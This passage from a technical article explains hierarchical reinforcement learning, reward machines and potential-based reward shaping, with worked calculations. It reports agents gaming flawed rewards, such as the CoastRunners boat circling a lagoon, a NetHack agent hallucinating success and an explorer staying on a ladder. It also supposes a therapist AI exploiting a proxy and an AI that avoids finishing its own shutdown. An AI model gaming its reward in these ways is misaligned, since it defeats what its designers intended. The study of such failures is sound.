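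### The calculation on a line

Suppose the agent is on a straight line. Coffee machine A is 2 steps to the left, coffee machine B is 4 steps to the right, and the office is 5 steps to the right. The discount factor is 0.9 and both rewards are 1.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the coffee | 2 | 4 |
| Steps to deliver it, in total | 9 | 5 |
| Value to the controller | $0.9^1 = 0.9$ | $0.9^3 = 0.729$ |
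| Value to the task | $0.9^8 = 0.430$ | $0.9^4 = 0.656$ |

The controller chooses machine A, although machine B is better for the task. The agent walks left to A for its coffee, then turns round and passes B one step before reaching the office.

Changing the size of the bonus doesn't help. With a bonus of $b$, the controller compares $0.9b$ for A with $0.729b$ for B, so it prefers A for every positive $b$. Changing the discount doesn't help either, because $\gamma$ is greater than $\gamma^3$ for any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With no discounting, the controller would value both machines equally and have no reason to choose the correct one. A penalty of 1 per move, as in Dietterich's maze, gives −2 for A and −4 for B, so the controller still prefers A.

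For a flat agent that gets the same bonus once, on top of the task reward, however, the route through A is worth $0.9b + 0.430$ and the route through B is worth $0.729b + 0.656$, so B is better as long as $b$ is below about 1.32. Separating the two rewards made the size of the bonus harmless in the six-state corridor, but here it removes the controller's only incentive to choose B.

### Faster at first, worse in the end

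Toro Icarte and colleagues compared their hierarchical method with a flat one they call counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), which also uses the reward machine. After every real move, the program works out what reward and next stage the same move would have produced in each of the other stages, and the agent learns from all of these results. For instance, if the agent walks into the office without coffee, it learns that doing so with coffee earns a reward of 1.

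CRM keeps a single table of estimates for position $s$, stage $u$ and action $a$, and moves each one toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', u', a')$$

When the agent picks up coffee, $u'$ is the "has coffee" stage, so the value of the pickup includes the value of the later delivery. On the line, having coffee at A is worth 0.531, because the office is still seven steps away, while having it at B is worth 1. The agent can therefore learn that B is the better choice, and CRM gives it no goal bonus that would draw it to A.

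When values are stored in a table, CRM provably converges to the best policy under the same conditions as Q-learning, because the imagined results occur with the same probabilities as real ones.

The main office experiment used four tasks: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four marked squares. The agent switched tasks after each episode. Over 60 trials with $\gamma = 0.9$, CRM quickly learned to do all four as well as possible. The hierarchical method improved faster at first but settled on worse policies. The same thing happened in 60 further trials on the hardest task, delivering both coffee and mail. The four-task average probably understates the loss on the delivery tasks, because it includes the patrol task, where each target is a single square and the agent can't choose the wrong one.

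How bad a detour looks depends on the scoring method. Toro Icarte and colleagues use average reward per step, so a route of 104 steps scores 0.96 relative to a best route of 100. It would score only 0.66 by discounted reward, because each of the four extra steps multiplies the reward by 0.9. The detour on the line also adds four steps, so its discounted score is the same. But it takes 9 steps instead of 5, so it scores only 0.56 by average reward per step.

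The loss was easier to see with a simulated running robot, which had 1,000 time steps to go back and forth between two points as often as it could. By the end of training, the CRM agent completed about 9 laps and the hierarchical one about 6. The CRM agent learned to slow down before each point so that it could turn quickly, while the hierarchical agent arrived at full speed and overshot. An ordinary flat learner was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

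Each end of the lap has only one place to go, so the nearest-machine explanation has to be broadened to cover this case. The robot's state includes its speed as well as its position, and it can satisfy "reach point A" by arriving at any speed. Even a subgoal that names a single location can therefore leave the robot a choice, like the one between coffee machines.

### Splitting the subgoal

One remedy is to replace "get coffee" with two subgoals, "go to machine A" and "go to machine B". The upper level then chooses the machine instead of the controller, and it can learn from task reward that B is worth 0.656 and A only 0.430. In the two rooms, one subtask per door would work the same way.

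This remedy depends on how the upper level discounts. Both routes on the line consist of two goals, the coffee and then the office. h-DQN's meta-controller discounts once per goal, so it would value both routes at 0.9 and have no reason to prefer B unless each step also carried a penalty. The hierarchical method in the office experiments discounts every step, so it would learn the difference in value between the routes.

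Splitting subgoals gives the agent more to learn and requires the designer to know which differences matter. Two coffee machines are easy to list, but the list for the running robot would have to cover arrival speeds and perhaps joint positions.

Better learning at the upper level can't make up for a missing subgoal. In *Non-asymptotic Convergence of Average-reward Q-learning with Options*, Saha, Deb and colleagues (2026) proved that the expected squared error of option Q-learning falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of updates, and they extended the result to reward machines. But the learned values only rank the options the designer supplied. If the only coffee option goes to machine A, the upper level can learn that option's value accurately and still have no option for going to machine B.

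Letting the upper level choose more often addresses a different problem, the loss from having to finish each subtask before choosing another. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* measures this loss. In its grid world, where each move gives a reward of −1, the standard agent's average return was −12. Letting the same agent choose again at every step raised this to −11, and training it to choose at every step raised it to −8. Choosing again is useful when, for example, a random slip has made a different subtask more attractive. The coffee agent would gain nothing, because "get coffee" is still its only sensible choice at every step before the pickup.

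### Telling the controller what comes next

Another remedy is to keep the single subgoal but make its bonus depend on where the agent ends up. Dietterich points out that in the two rooms, pseudo-rewards of −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one would make the recursively optimal policy hierarchically optimal as well. On the line, bonuses of 0.478 at A and 0.9 at B would give the controller exactly the task's values, 0.430 and 0.656. The bonuses don't have to be exact, as long as B's is at least about 1.24 times A's.

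But these pseudo-rewards depend on how well the agent can do the rest of the task, which it hasn't learned yet. Dietterich discusses a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses, solves the whole hierarchy, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the problem several times isn't always faster than solving it once without a hierarchy. A method by Parr (1998) prepares a set of policies for each subtask using different pseudo-rewards, which requires a long series of computationally intensive steps. Dietterich concludes that in practice the programmer has to choose the pseudo-rewards.

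A learner can avoid the guessing by updating its estimates across the boundary between subtasks. In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learning one option for each change of stage generally gives a suboptimal policy, but learning one policy for each stage can give an optimal one because each stage's estimates include the value of the next stage. CRM does the same with one table.

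*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a recent robotics paper, tries a compromise by training a single policy that doesn't receive a subgoal. A separate network estimates how well the robot will do on every subgoal, including later ones, and the policy learns to maximize a weighted sum of these estimates. With the rewards from the line, equal weights on getting the coffee and delivering it would give 1.330 for A and 1.385 for B, so the agent would go to B. If the weight on getting the coffee were more than 1.32 times the weight on delivering it, the agent would go to A. The agent's choice therefore depends on the weights, just as a flat agent's choice depends on the size of its bonus.

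VADAR learned long kitchen tasks even when the robot's initial policy, copied from demonstrations, almost never succeeded. Taking later subgoals into account made the robot less short-sighted. Saxena and colleagues also found that estimating whether the robot would reach the intermediate subgoals improved learning when the policy used only the estimate for the final one. An agent can apparently benefit from predicting whether it will reach a subgoal without being rewarded for pursuing it. The method still needs something, such as a vision-language model, to check every subgoal during training, but not once the robot is in use.

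Correct subtask rewards may not be enough if the subtask policy is only approximately optimal. *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) gives the example of a subtask with two endings, one worth 1 and the other 0.99. A policy can score within 1% of the best and still always finish at the ending worth 0.99. The upper level would then plan around an ending that never happens. Two policies can also score the same on a subtask while collecting different amounts of task reward along the way. According to the paper, earlier work on learning subtasks in parallel had ignored these problems.

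All these methods give up some of the independence Dietterich wanted. If the office moved next to machine A, an agent that had learned "go to machine B" as a separate skill could keep it and change only the upper level's choice. A "get coffee" policy trained with the value of the old delivery route would itself have to change.

### When the flat method is worse

CRM's main drawbacks are that it relies on a correct reward machine and reliable detection of events, and that its guarantee applies to tabular learning, not to neural networks. It also needs more computation than ordinary Q-learning. Training on all four office tasks took 2.9 seconds with ordinary Q-learning, 32.1 with CRM and 38.6 with the hierarchical method.

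The more serious problem is that CRM has no goal bonus to help it find a rare reward. To show this, Toro Icarte and colleagues gave the running robot a second task, in which it had to pass a series of markers and got its large reward only at the last one. CRM's method of imagining the same move at a different stage doesn't help much here, because the robot must still reach the last marker before any stage produces the reward. The hierarchical agent got a bonus at every marker and learned to finish in under 90 steps. The CRM agent was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs. In this task, the fastest way to each marker was close to the best way to do the whole task, so the hierarchical agent lost little by ignoring what came next.

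Some researchers therefore accept recursive optimality in exchange for faster exploration. In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023) let one reward machine call another, so an agent can reuse a skill such as making a bucket in several larger tasks. Each lowest-level option gets a reward of 1 for meeting its own condition, and they state that the resulting policies will be recursively optimal, or approximately so with neural networks. To collect its first successful examples in one crafting task, set in four rooms with deadly lava, an agent exploring with single actions needed 128 times as many episodes as one using skills it had already learned. The skills helped much less in open grids without lava, where episodes were long.

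### Following longer instructions

The same trade-off appears in agents that follow instructions they haven't seen in training. The instructions are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language that can express requirements such as "reach red or purple, and green after that, without touching blue". *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) trains an agent on single subgoals, each with a list of things to avoid. The agent then works through a longer instruction one subgoal at a time. This simplifies training because the agent doesn't need to practise on whole instructions or on a graded series of them.

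An agent trained on single subgoals can't tell which of two acceptable subgoals will make the next one harder. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) tests this with an agent whose policy receives the structure of the whole instruction. When told to reach purple or red, and then green, in a setting where purple was the wrong choice, this agent tried to avoid purple in 95% of cases. It did much better on these tests than the agent trained on single subgoals.

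Seeing the whole instruction also has a drawback. In *Jaxolotl*, Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) rebuilt six of these methods in one system so that differences in code and testing wouldn't affect the comparison. The methods that could plan beyond the current subgoal performed worse as the number of events an instruction might mention grew. The methods that did better with many events planned only for the current subgoal, and they also relied on a custom rule for each environment to reduce the agent's observations to what mattered for that subgoal.

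## Bonuses an agent can collect again and again

An agent that fetches coffee from the nearest machine may take a detour but still reaches the office. If it earned a bonus for every cup, it might keep collecting coffee and never go there. The risk is greatest for a flat agent, because it has no upper level that learns from task reward alone.

An early case involved a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance the bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiment, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. (Later accounts sometimes have it circling the goal.)

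Some geometry shows how the agent gained reward by circling. Suppose the reward is proportional to the distance gained toward the goal. On a circle of radius $r$, half of each lap brings the bicycle $2r$ closer, and the other half takes it back without a penalty. A lap is $2\pi r$ long, so the agent is rewarded for about a third of the distance it rides. A straight ride earns a kilometre's worth of reward and then ends. The circling agent has earned as much after 3.1 km, which is ten laps at a radius of 50 metres, and it can keep going.

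In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a row of four positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Every move has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction, so a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1. An agent that doesn't discount future rewards can therefore collect more than 100 by going back and forth for long enough.

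### The loop in a corridor

With discounting, one can calculate how large a bonus has to be before looping pays. Suppose an agent is standing on a cell 10 steps from a final reward of 1, and it gets a bonus $b$ every time it enters that cell. The discount factor is 0.99. If the agent keeps stepping off the cell and back on, it collects the bonus on every second move:

$$b\,(\gamma + \gamma^3 + \gamma^5 + \dots) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,b \approx 49.7\,b$$

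Walking to the end is worth $\gamma^9 \approx 0.914$, so looping is better whenever $b$ is above about 0.018. A bonus of 2% of the final reward is enough to stop a perfectly trained agent from ever finishing. The agent keeps looping because each loop returns it to the same position with the same choice.

A higher discount factor makes a repeatable bonus more harmful, although it made the earlier bonus that ended the attempt harmless. The agent values the final reward more, but its estimate of an endless stream of small bonuses grows much faster. The largest safe bonus for this corridor is $\gamma^8(1-\gamma^2)$, which is 0.082 at $\gamma = 0.9$, 0.018 at 0.99 and 0.002 at 0.999. It never exceeds 0.082, so a bonus of 0.1 is unsafe at any discount factor.

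A time limit helps only if the agent observes how much time remains. With 100 steps left, such an agent can loop for 90 steps and use the last ten to finish, while one that observes only its position will loop until the time runs out.

In h-DQN, the controller can't start this loop by itself, because each pursuit ends when it reaches the goal. The meta-controller could start it by alternating between two neighbouring cells as goals but, as in the six-state corridor, it has no incentive to, because the loop earns no task reward, while choosing the far end is worth 1. Moves never fail here, so nothing would interrupt the loop. If the meta-controller also received the critic's bonus of 1 for every goal reached, the loop would be worth $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$, compared with 2 for going to the far end.

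### When the task's own score rewards a loop

Separating the two rewards protects the upper level only if the task reward is sound. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The player gets points for hitting targets along the course, but none for progress around it. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the boat raced.

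The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets, timing its movements to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than a boat could score by completing the course normally.

The points for hitting targets were the game's own score, not a bonus OpenAI had added. DeepMind (2020) describes them as a shaping reward, meaning one given along the way to make the objective easier to learn, which reasonably explains why a game designer might put targets along a race course. An h-DQN meta-controller would also have learned from the game's score, so it would have been rewarded for choosing the lagoon as its goal.

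Good exploration can make this kind of flaw easier to find. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, includes an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to play NetHack, a dungeon exploration game. The agent's intrinsic reward came from a model trained on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded at one task 40% of the time, which surprised the researchers. It had learned to take a drug that made its character hallucinate having reached the goal. The researchers suspected that the intrinsic reward had led the agent to explore more deeply and so find rarer features of the game.

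According to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), agents in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist have also gone round in circles to collect the same small reward repeatedly. They could have scored more by playing on, so the fault lay in what they had learned, not in how the game was scored. Discounting can contribute to this, since it favours a small reward now over a larger one that takes hundreds of steps to reach.

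### The top of the ladder

OpenAI suggested that demonstrations or human feedback might prevent cases like the boat race. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined the two on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. The agent never saw the score. It first imitated an expert player, then learned from a reward model, a neural network that assigns a reward to each screen.

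To train this model, an annotator compared pairs of clips, each 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds long. If the model's rewards add up to $R_1$ over the first clip and $R_2$ over the second, its predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Training adjusts the rewards so that these predictions match the annotator's choices. In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that compared the clips by their true game score, which made many trials possible. The full schedule used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps.

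In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged about 3,000 points, compared with 4,640 for a similar agent trained on the real score. While this agent trained, the annotator kept comparing new clips and the reward model kept changing. Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. Its predicted reward rose during training while its actual score fell.

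In a video released with the study, the explorer in Montezuma's Revenge climbs a ladder that it must use to get the key, but stays at the top rung. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that the learned reward is high during the climb. In Private Eye, the player is supposed to jump up to a window and catch a suspect, but the agent moves left and right underneath the window, collecting learned reward.

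Even a small reward on a ladder can produce this result. Ibarz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward of $\rho$ on every step is worth $100\rho$ to an agent that stays forever. Suppose the key is 20 steps away and the model gives it a single reward $K$, which is worth $0.99^{19}K$, or $0.826K$, at the ladder. If nothing else followed the key, staying would be better whenever $\rho$ was more than about 0.8% of $K$. The researchers had also hidden the ends of lives and games from the agent, so to the agent the game never stopped.

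Ibarz and colleagues attribute these failures to imprecise timing. The comparisons depend only on the total reward in a clip, so if the explorer climbs a ladder and takes the key within the same 25 steps, the annotator's choice doesn't show which steps earned the points. A model that gives some credit to the ladder can fit the data almost as well as one that gives it all to the key. This does little harm as long as the agent always goes on to take the key, as it did in the clips the model learned from.

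Continued feedback usually solved the problem. When an agent began to exploit the reward model, its new behaviour appeared in the clips, and the annotator's comparisons then lowered the reward the model predicted for that behaviour. Scores sometimes dropped for a while, particularly when some labels were wrong, but Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. The remedy requires an annotator who can recognize the loop as worthless and who keeps comparing clips.

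### Paying for changes in a score

There is also a way to design a bonus so that no loop can profit from it. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this method, potential-based shaping, in 1999. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it gets a bonus of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that every policy that is best with this bonus is also best without it, and vice versa.

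The proof comes from adding up the bonuses along a path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$, with the usual discounting:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second. The same happens to $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$, and so on down the line. After $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

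$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

On an infinite path, the first term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonuses then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given state changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same.

Klassen gives a different proof, which subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of the equation that defines the correct Q values. By either proof, the bonus shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so a policy within 1 point of the best without the bonus is still within 1 point of the best with it.

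In the corridor, let the cell have potential $\varphi$ and every other state have potential zero. The agent gets $0.99\varphi$ for entering the cell but pays $\varphi$ for leaving it. If it stands on the cell and loops forever, its bonuses come to

$$-\varphi + \gamma^2\varphi - \gamma^2\varphi + \gamma^4\varphi - \dots = -\varphi$$

If the agent walks to the end, it loses $\varphi$ on the first step and gets the final reward, for a total of $0.914 - \varphi$. Finishing is better by 0.914 for any $\varphi$, just as it would be with no bonus.

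Klassen's version of the bicycle works the same way. A step forward gives a reward of $-1+3$ and a step back gives $-1-3$, so each round trip loses 2 points, the same as without the designer's added rewards.

### Conditions on the guarantee

The bonus has to use the same discount factor as the learner. Srivastava and Jerath's printed algorithm for robot mazes omitted it. In the corridor, if the bonus is simply $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, the agent loses $\varphi$ when it leaves the cell and gets all of $\varphi$ back one step later. Looping forever is then worth about $-0.50\varphi$, while finishing is still worth $0.914 - \varphi$, so looping is better once $\varphi$ is above about 1.84.

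The term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ also matters when an episode ends, because it doesn't shrink to zero. Without discounting, it equals the potential of the final state. If one exit has potential 5 and another has potential 0, the agent gets 5 more points for leaving by the first, as it would from an ordinary bonus, so all exits must have equal potentials. Klassen's bicycle goal has a potential of 9, which is harmless because the ride can't end anywhere else. An undiscounted task must also be certain to end, or the totals may have no limit.

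With discounting, giving every exit the same potential isn't enough unless that potential is zero. Suppose every exit has potential 5 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The leftover term is 4.5 for an agent that leaves after 10 steps and 2.7 for one that leaves after 60, so the agent gains by leaving sooner. The original theorem avoids this by treating an exit as a state the agent never leaves, where the bonus continues at $-(1-\gamma)\Phi$ per step and eventually cancels the leftover term. Most programs stop at the exit and skip those steps, but setting the exit's potential to zero has the same effect. If an episode stops at a time limit and the learner treats that as a true ending, the last state's potential has to count as zero too.

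Finally, the potential can depend only on what the agent's state includes. One of the test tasks in Klassen's slides is a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then go to the goal. The potential there is

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{4.5 - n}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. Each flag raises the potential by $t/5$, so this is a goal bonus in potential-based form. The agent can't lose a flag and pick it up again, and its state records which ones it has. Researchers have put novelty bonuses into potential-based form as well, though visit counts make the state harder to define.

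### What shaping doesn't promise

The theorem concerns the best policy, and an agent may take a long time to find it. In fact, for a learner that uses a table, potential-based shaping does nothing that a different set of starting estimates couldn't do. To see this, write the shaped learner's estimates as $Q'$. The bracket in its Q-learning update is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q'(s',a') - Q'(s,a)$$

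Rearranging the terms gives

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q'(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q'(s,a) + \Phi(s)\big]$$

which is the bracket for an ordinary learner whose estimates are $Q' + \Phi$. If the shaped learner starts with zeros and the ordinary one starts with $\Phi(s)$ for every action in $s$, the same experience changes both by the same amount. They also choose the same actions, since adding $\Phi(s)$ to every action in a state doesn't change which is highest. For such a learner, shaping therefore amounts to what Sutton and Barto suggested, which was to put advice into the initial estimates. A designer can't easily set the initial estimates of a neural network, so the bonus may be the more practical form there.

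How much this helps depends on the potential. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the true value of each state. In the corridor, every step to the right would then give a reward of exactly 0, and a step to the left from the tenth cell would bring an immediate penalty of about 0.018. The agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. But a designer who knew every state's value would already have solved the task. Even the true values may not be enough if the agent starts with unsuitable estimates, as in Müller and Kudenko's grid.

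A bad potential can also make an agent behave badly for a long time before it converges. Suppose the designer wants a one-time bonus for reaching the cell in the corridor. The agent's state records whether it has been there, and all states after the visit have a potential of 2. The agent gets 1.98 on its first arrival and loses 0.02 on every later step. The final step subtracts the full 2 from the reward for finishing, so the agent receives $1 - 2 = -1$. The first time the agent reaches the end, it learns that this last move is worse than its other moves, because its estimates for those are still close to zero. It will avoid the exit until the small losses have pulled those estimates below −1. An ordinary learner would have the same problem if its initial estimates for those states were 2, when they are worth at most 1.

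Shaping also does not fix a faulty task reward. A potential-based bonus for progress around the course might help the CoastRunners agent learn to race at first, but staying in the lagoon would still give the highest return.

### Paying for value itself

A potential-based bonus rewards the agent for a change in score between states. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy constructed an example in which rewarding the agent with the score itself, at every step, can produce the worst possible behaviour. This can happen even though accurate scores would give the agent more reward for being in better positions.

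They distinguish terminal goals, which a person wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which are means to something else. The true reward $r$ covers only terminal goals. The value $V_*$ of a state also takes in the rewards that a well-behaved agent would go on to earn from there. (Since their example never ends, they measure these relative to the long-run average.) A proxy reward $\hat r$ conflates the two if, apart from a change of scale and a constant, it is a mixture of them:

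$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

The degree of conflation, $\beta$, is above 0 and at most 1. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes the hopeful view that such a proxy just encourages behaviour people already consider desirable.

The example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
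| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\epsilon$, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | $M$ | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The best policy always moves. It spends an average of $1/\epsilon$ steps in the common state, then one in each of the others, and earns $M - 1$ per cycle. Its average reward per step is

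$$\frac{M-1}{1/\epsilon + 2} = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1 + 2\epsilon}$$

The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average of −1.

Take $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. A cycle then lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, so the best policy averages 0.186. The table shows the true reward, the value of each state (shifted so that the common state has value 0), and a proxy that mixes in 7% of the value:

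| State | True reward | Value | Proxy, $\beta = 0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.63 | 0.37 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.81 | 19.99 |

The proxy still gives the terminal goal more than fifty times as much reward as the instrumental goal. But staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.37 per step, while moving on to the terminal goal earns only $(0.37 + 19.99)/102 = 0.20$ per step, because the agent must then spend about 100 steps in the common state. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal, and its true average reward is −1.

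The switch happens at $\beta \approx 0.061$. For small $\epsilon$, the critical value is roughly $1/M + \epsilon$, so with $M = 20$ a conflation of less than 5% never causes the switch. The general theorem lets $M$ grow. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, maximizing the proxy gives the worst possible average for some sufficiently large $M$ and small $\epsilon$. The proof uses $M > 9/\beta^2$ and $\epsilon < \beta/3$. At 7% conflation, that requires $M$ above about 1,800, although 20 was enough in the calculation above.

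The same values would have been harmless as potentials. The agent would gain 18.63 for reaching the instrumental goal and 1.19 for moving on, then lose 19.81 on returning to the common state, so the total over a cycle would be zero, apart from rounding. Staying at the instrumental goal would not change the potential, so the agent would receive only its true reward of −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues mention a related 2024 result by Knox and colleagues on the advantage function, which measures how much worse an action is than the best one available. Using it as the reward preserves the best policies, but agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learned reward only approximated it. Errors in a potential are safer because even a wrong potential cancels along any path, while errors in a learned reward generally don't.

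### How value gets into a learned reward

People may judge a clip partly by where it seems to lead. Someone comparing two clips from Montezuma's Revenge might prefer the one where the explorer is approaching the key, even though neither clip contains any points. In the model of choice used by Marklund and colleagues, a person scores each clip by the reward in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The usual reward-learning method, which uses the two-clip formula above, assumes that only the reward in the clip matters.

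Their second theorem shows how far wrong this can go. Suppose each comparison is between two single moves from the same starting state. The starting state's reward is the same in both clips and cancels, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The learner treats the difference in value as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states together, the learned reward equals $V_*$ plus a constant. The conflation is then complete, with $\beta = 1$. In the three-state example, this leads to the worst policy whenever

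$$M > \frac{1 + \epsilon + \epsilon^2}{1 - \epsilon^2}$$

At $\epsilon = 0.01$, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough. Longer clips contain more actual reward, and the learned reward then mixes reward and value.

The ladder is weaker evidence for this account than it looks. In his lecture notes, Van Roy says that people made the comparisons, and he attributes the case to a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues. But that study didn't include Montezuma's Revenge, and Marklund and colleagues credit Ibarz and colleagues instead. Ibarz and colleagues took their frozen reward models from the best of several runs. They did only one run per setting with human annotators, which suggests that a program labelled the clips. A program that compares clips by their score has no expectations about the key. The reward on the ladder may still resemble value, but bad timing would be enough to explain it.

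The results with human annotators fit the theory better. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball, which is a means to scoring, than about scoring points. Dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for the agent because it could then make an easy hit when play restarted. The annotators had instructions to judge only the outcomes visible in the clips, yet they tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. According to Ibarz and colleagues, this created "reward pits" that trapped agents in repetitive behaviour.

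### How far the result reaches

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties of the environment that make the failure possible:

- Some states give a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their actual reward is well below average.

The first property matters. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in the three-state example, the agent passes straight through the common state and can return to the terminal goal every three steps. With $M = 20$, the best policy averages 6.33 per step, and no degree of conflation makes staying at the instrumental goal better than moving. Even a proxy made entirely of value gives 6.67 per step for moving and 6.33 for staying.

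Marklund and colleagues prove the theorem about slight conflation only for their three-state example and leave a general version to future work. They also expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The use of long-run averages is a smaller limitation. With a discount factor of 0.99, $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, staying is the better choice once the proxy reward for the instrumental goal exceeds about 0.39, compared with 0.20 under averaging.

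Their account of Montezuma's Revenge is also too simple. The game continues through other rooms after the explorer has the key and completes the level, though they write that it ends there. Ibarz and colleagues' demonstrations averaged more than 33,000 points, so an agent that left the ladder could earn much more than the reward for one key. A learned reward that reflected those later points would make staying less attractive than in the example, though the explorer did stay.

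Their other cases are hypothetical. In one, a designer trains an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder on comparisons of professional transcripts. Treatment asks patients to resist a compulsion for a short time, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, and cured patients stop coming, the therapist may score highest on this proxy by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. In another, an AI system's task is to shut down. If it is rewarded for steps toward shutting down, it may have a reason to keep taking such steps and never finish.

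In all these cases, the proxy stays the same while the agent learns to exploit it. A clinic that noticed patients repeating the same exercise could change the reward, but the agent might then settle on another intermediate goal. In the Atari experiments, regular corrections like this prevented lasting loops.

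## Exploration bonuses in MiniGrid's door, key and corridor tasks

Potential-based shaping works when the designer can score every state in advance. Many exploration bonuses can't be based on such scores because they depend on everything the agent has seen so far. Researchers often test these bonuses, and ways of making them safer, in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds with rooms, doors and keys.

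A MiniGrid agent can turn, step forward, pick up or drop an object, and open a door. It usually sees only the 7 × 7 block of cells in front of it, and most tasks have a new layout in every episode. The only reward comes at the end. An agent that succeeds after $t$ steps usually gets

$$r = 1 - 0.9\,\frac{t}{t_{\max}}$$

where $t_{\max}$ is the time limit. Using a tenth of the time pays 0.91, and running out of time pays nothing.

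In the DoorKey task, a locked door separates the agent from the goal. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock the door and walk to the goal, but it gets no reward for the first two steps. In KeyCorridor, the key lies in one of several rooms off a corridor, so the agent has to search for it first.

A goal bonus in DoorKey would reward the agent for picking up the key. Most of the bonuses that researchers test in MiniGrid reward novelty instead. They don't single out the key, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well h-DQN would do with a list of objects. But a novelty bonus can distort the final policy in the same way as a goal bonus, and some of the fixes work for both.

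### Which bonus finds the reward

Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025), in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, compared four intrinsic rewards on four MiniGrid tasks. Every agent learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly and limits how far each update can move them. The four rewards were:

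- a count bonus, the familiar $1/\sqrt{N}$, with $N$ counting observations instead of states
- the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards the agent when a network fails to predict the result of its action
- an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choice of action unpredictable
- DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need", which trains ten skills and rewards each for reaching states where a second network can tell which skill is running

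DIAYN's reward conflicted with the task reward when the agent received both, so the DIAYN agent practised its skills for 25 million frames and then trained on the task for 15 million. The other agents trained for 40 million frames on the task reward plus their bonus. The table shows how many thousands of frames each agent needed to find the reward, averaged over five runs. DIAYN's figures exclude the 25 million practice frames.

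| | DoorKey 16 × 16, first time | DoorKey 16 × 16, third time | FourRooms, first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,242 | 3,187 | 25 |
| Count | 496 | 783 | 15 |
| ICM | 1,089 | 1,684 | 89 |
| Entropy | 595 | 3,301 | 2,479 |
| DIAYN | 2,087 | 2,517 | 29 |

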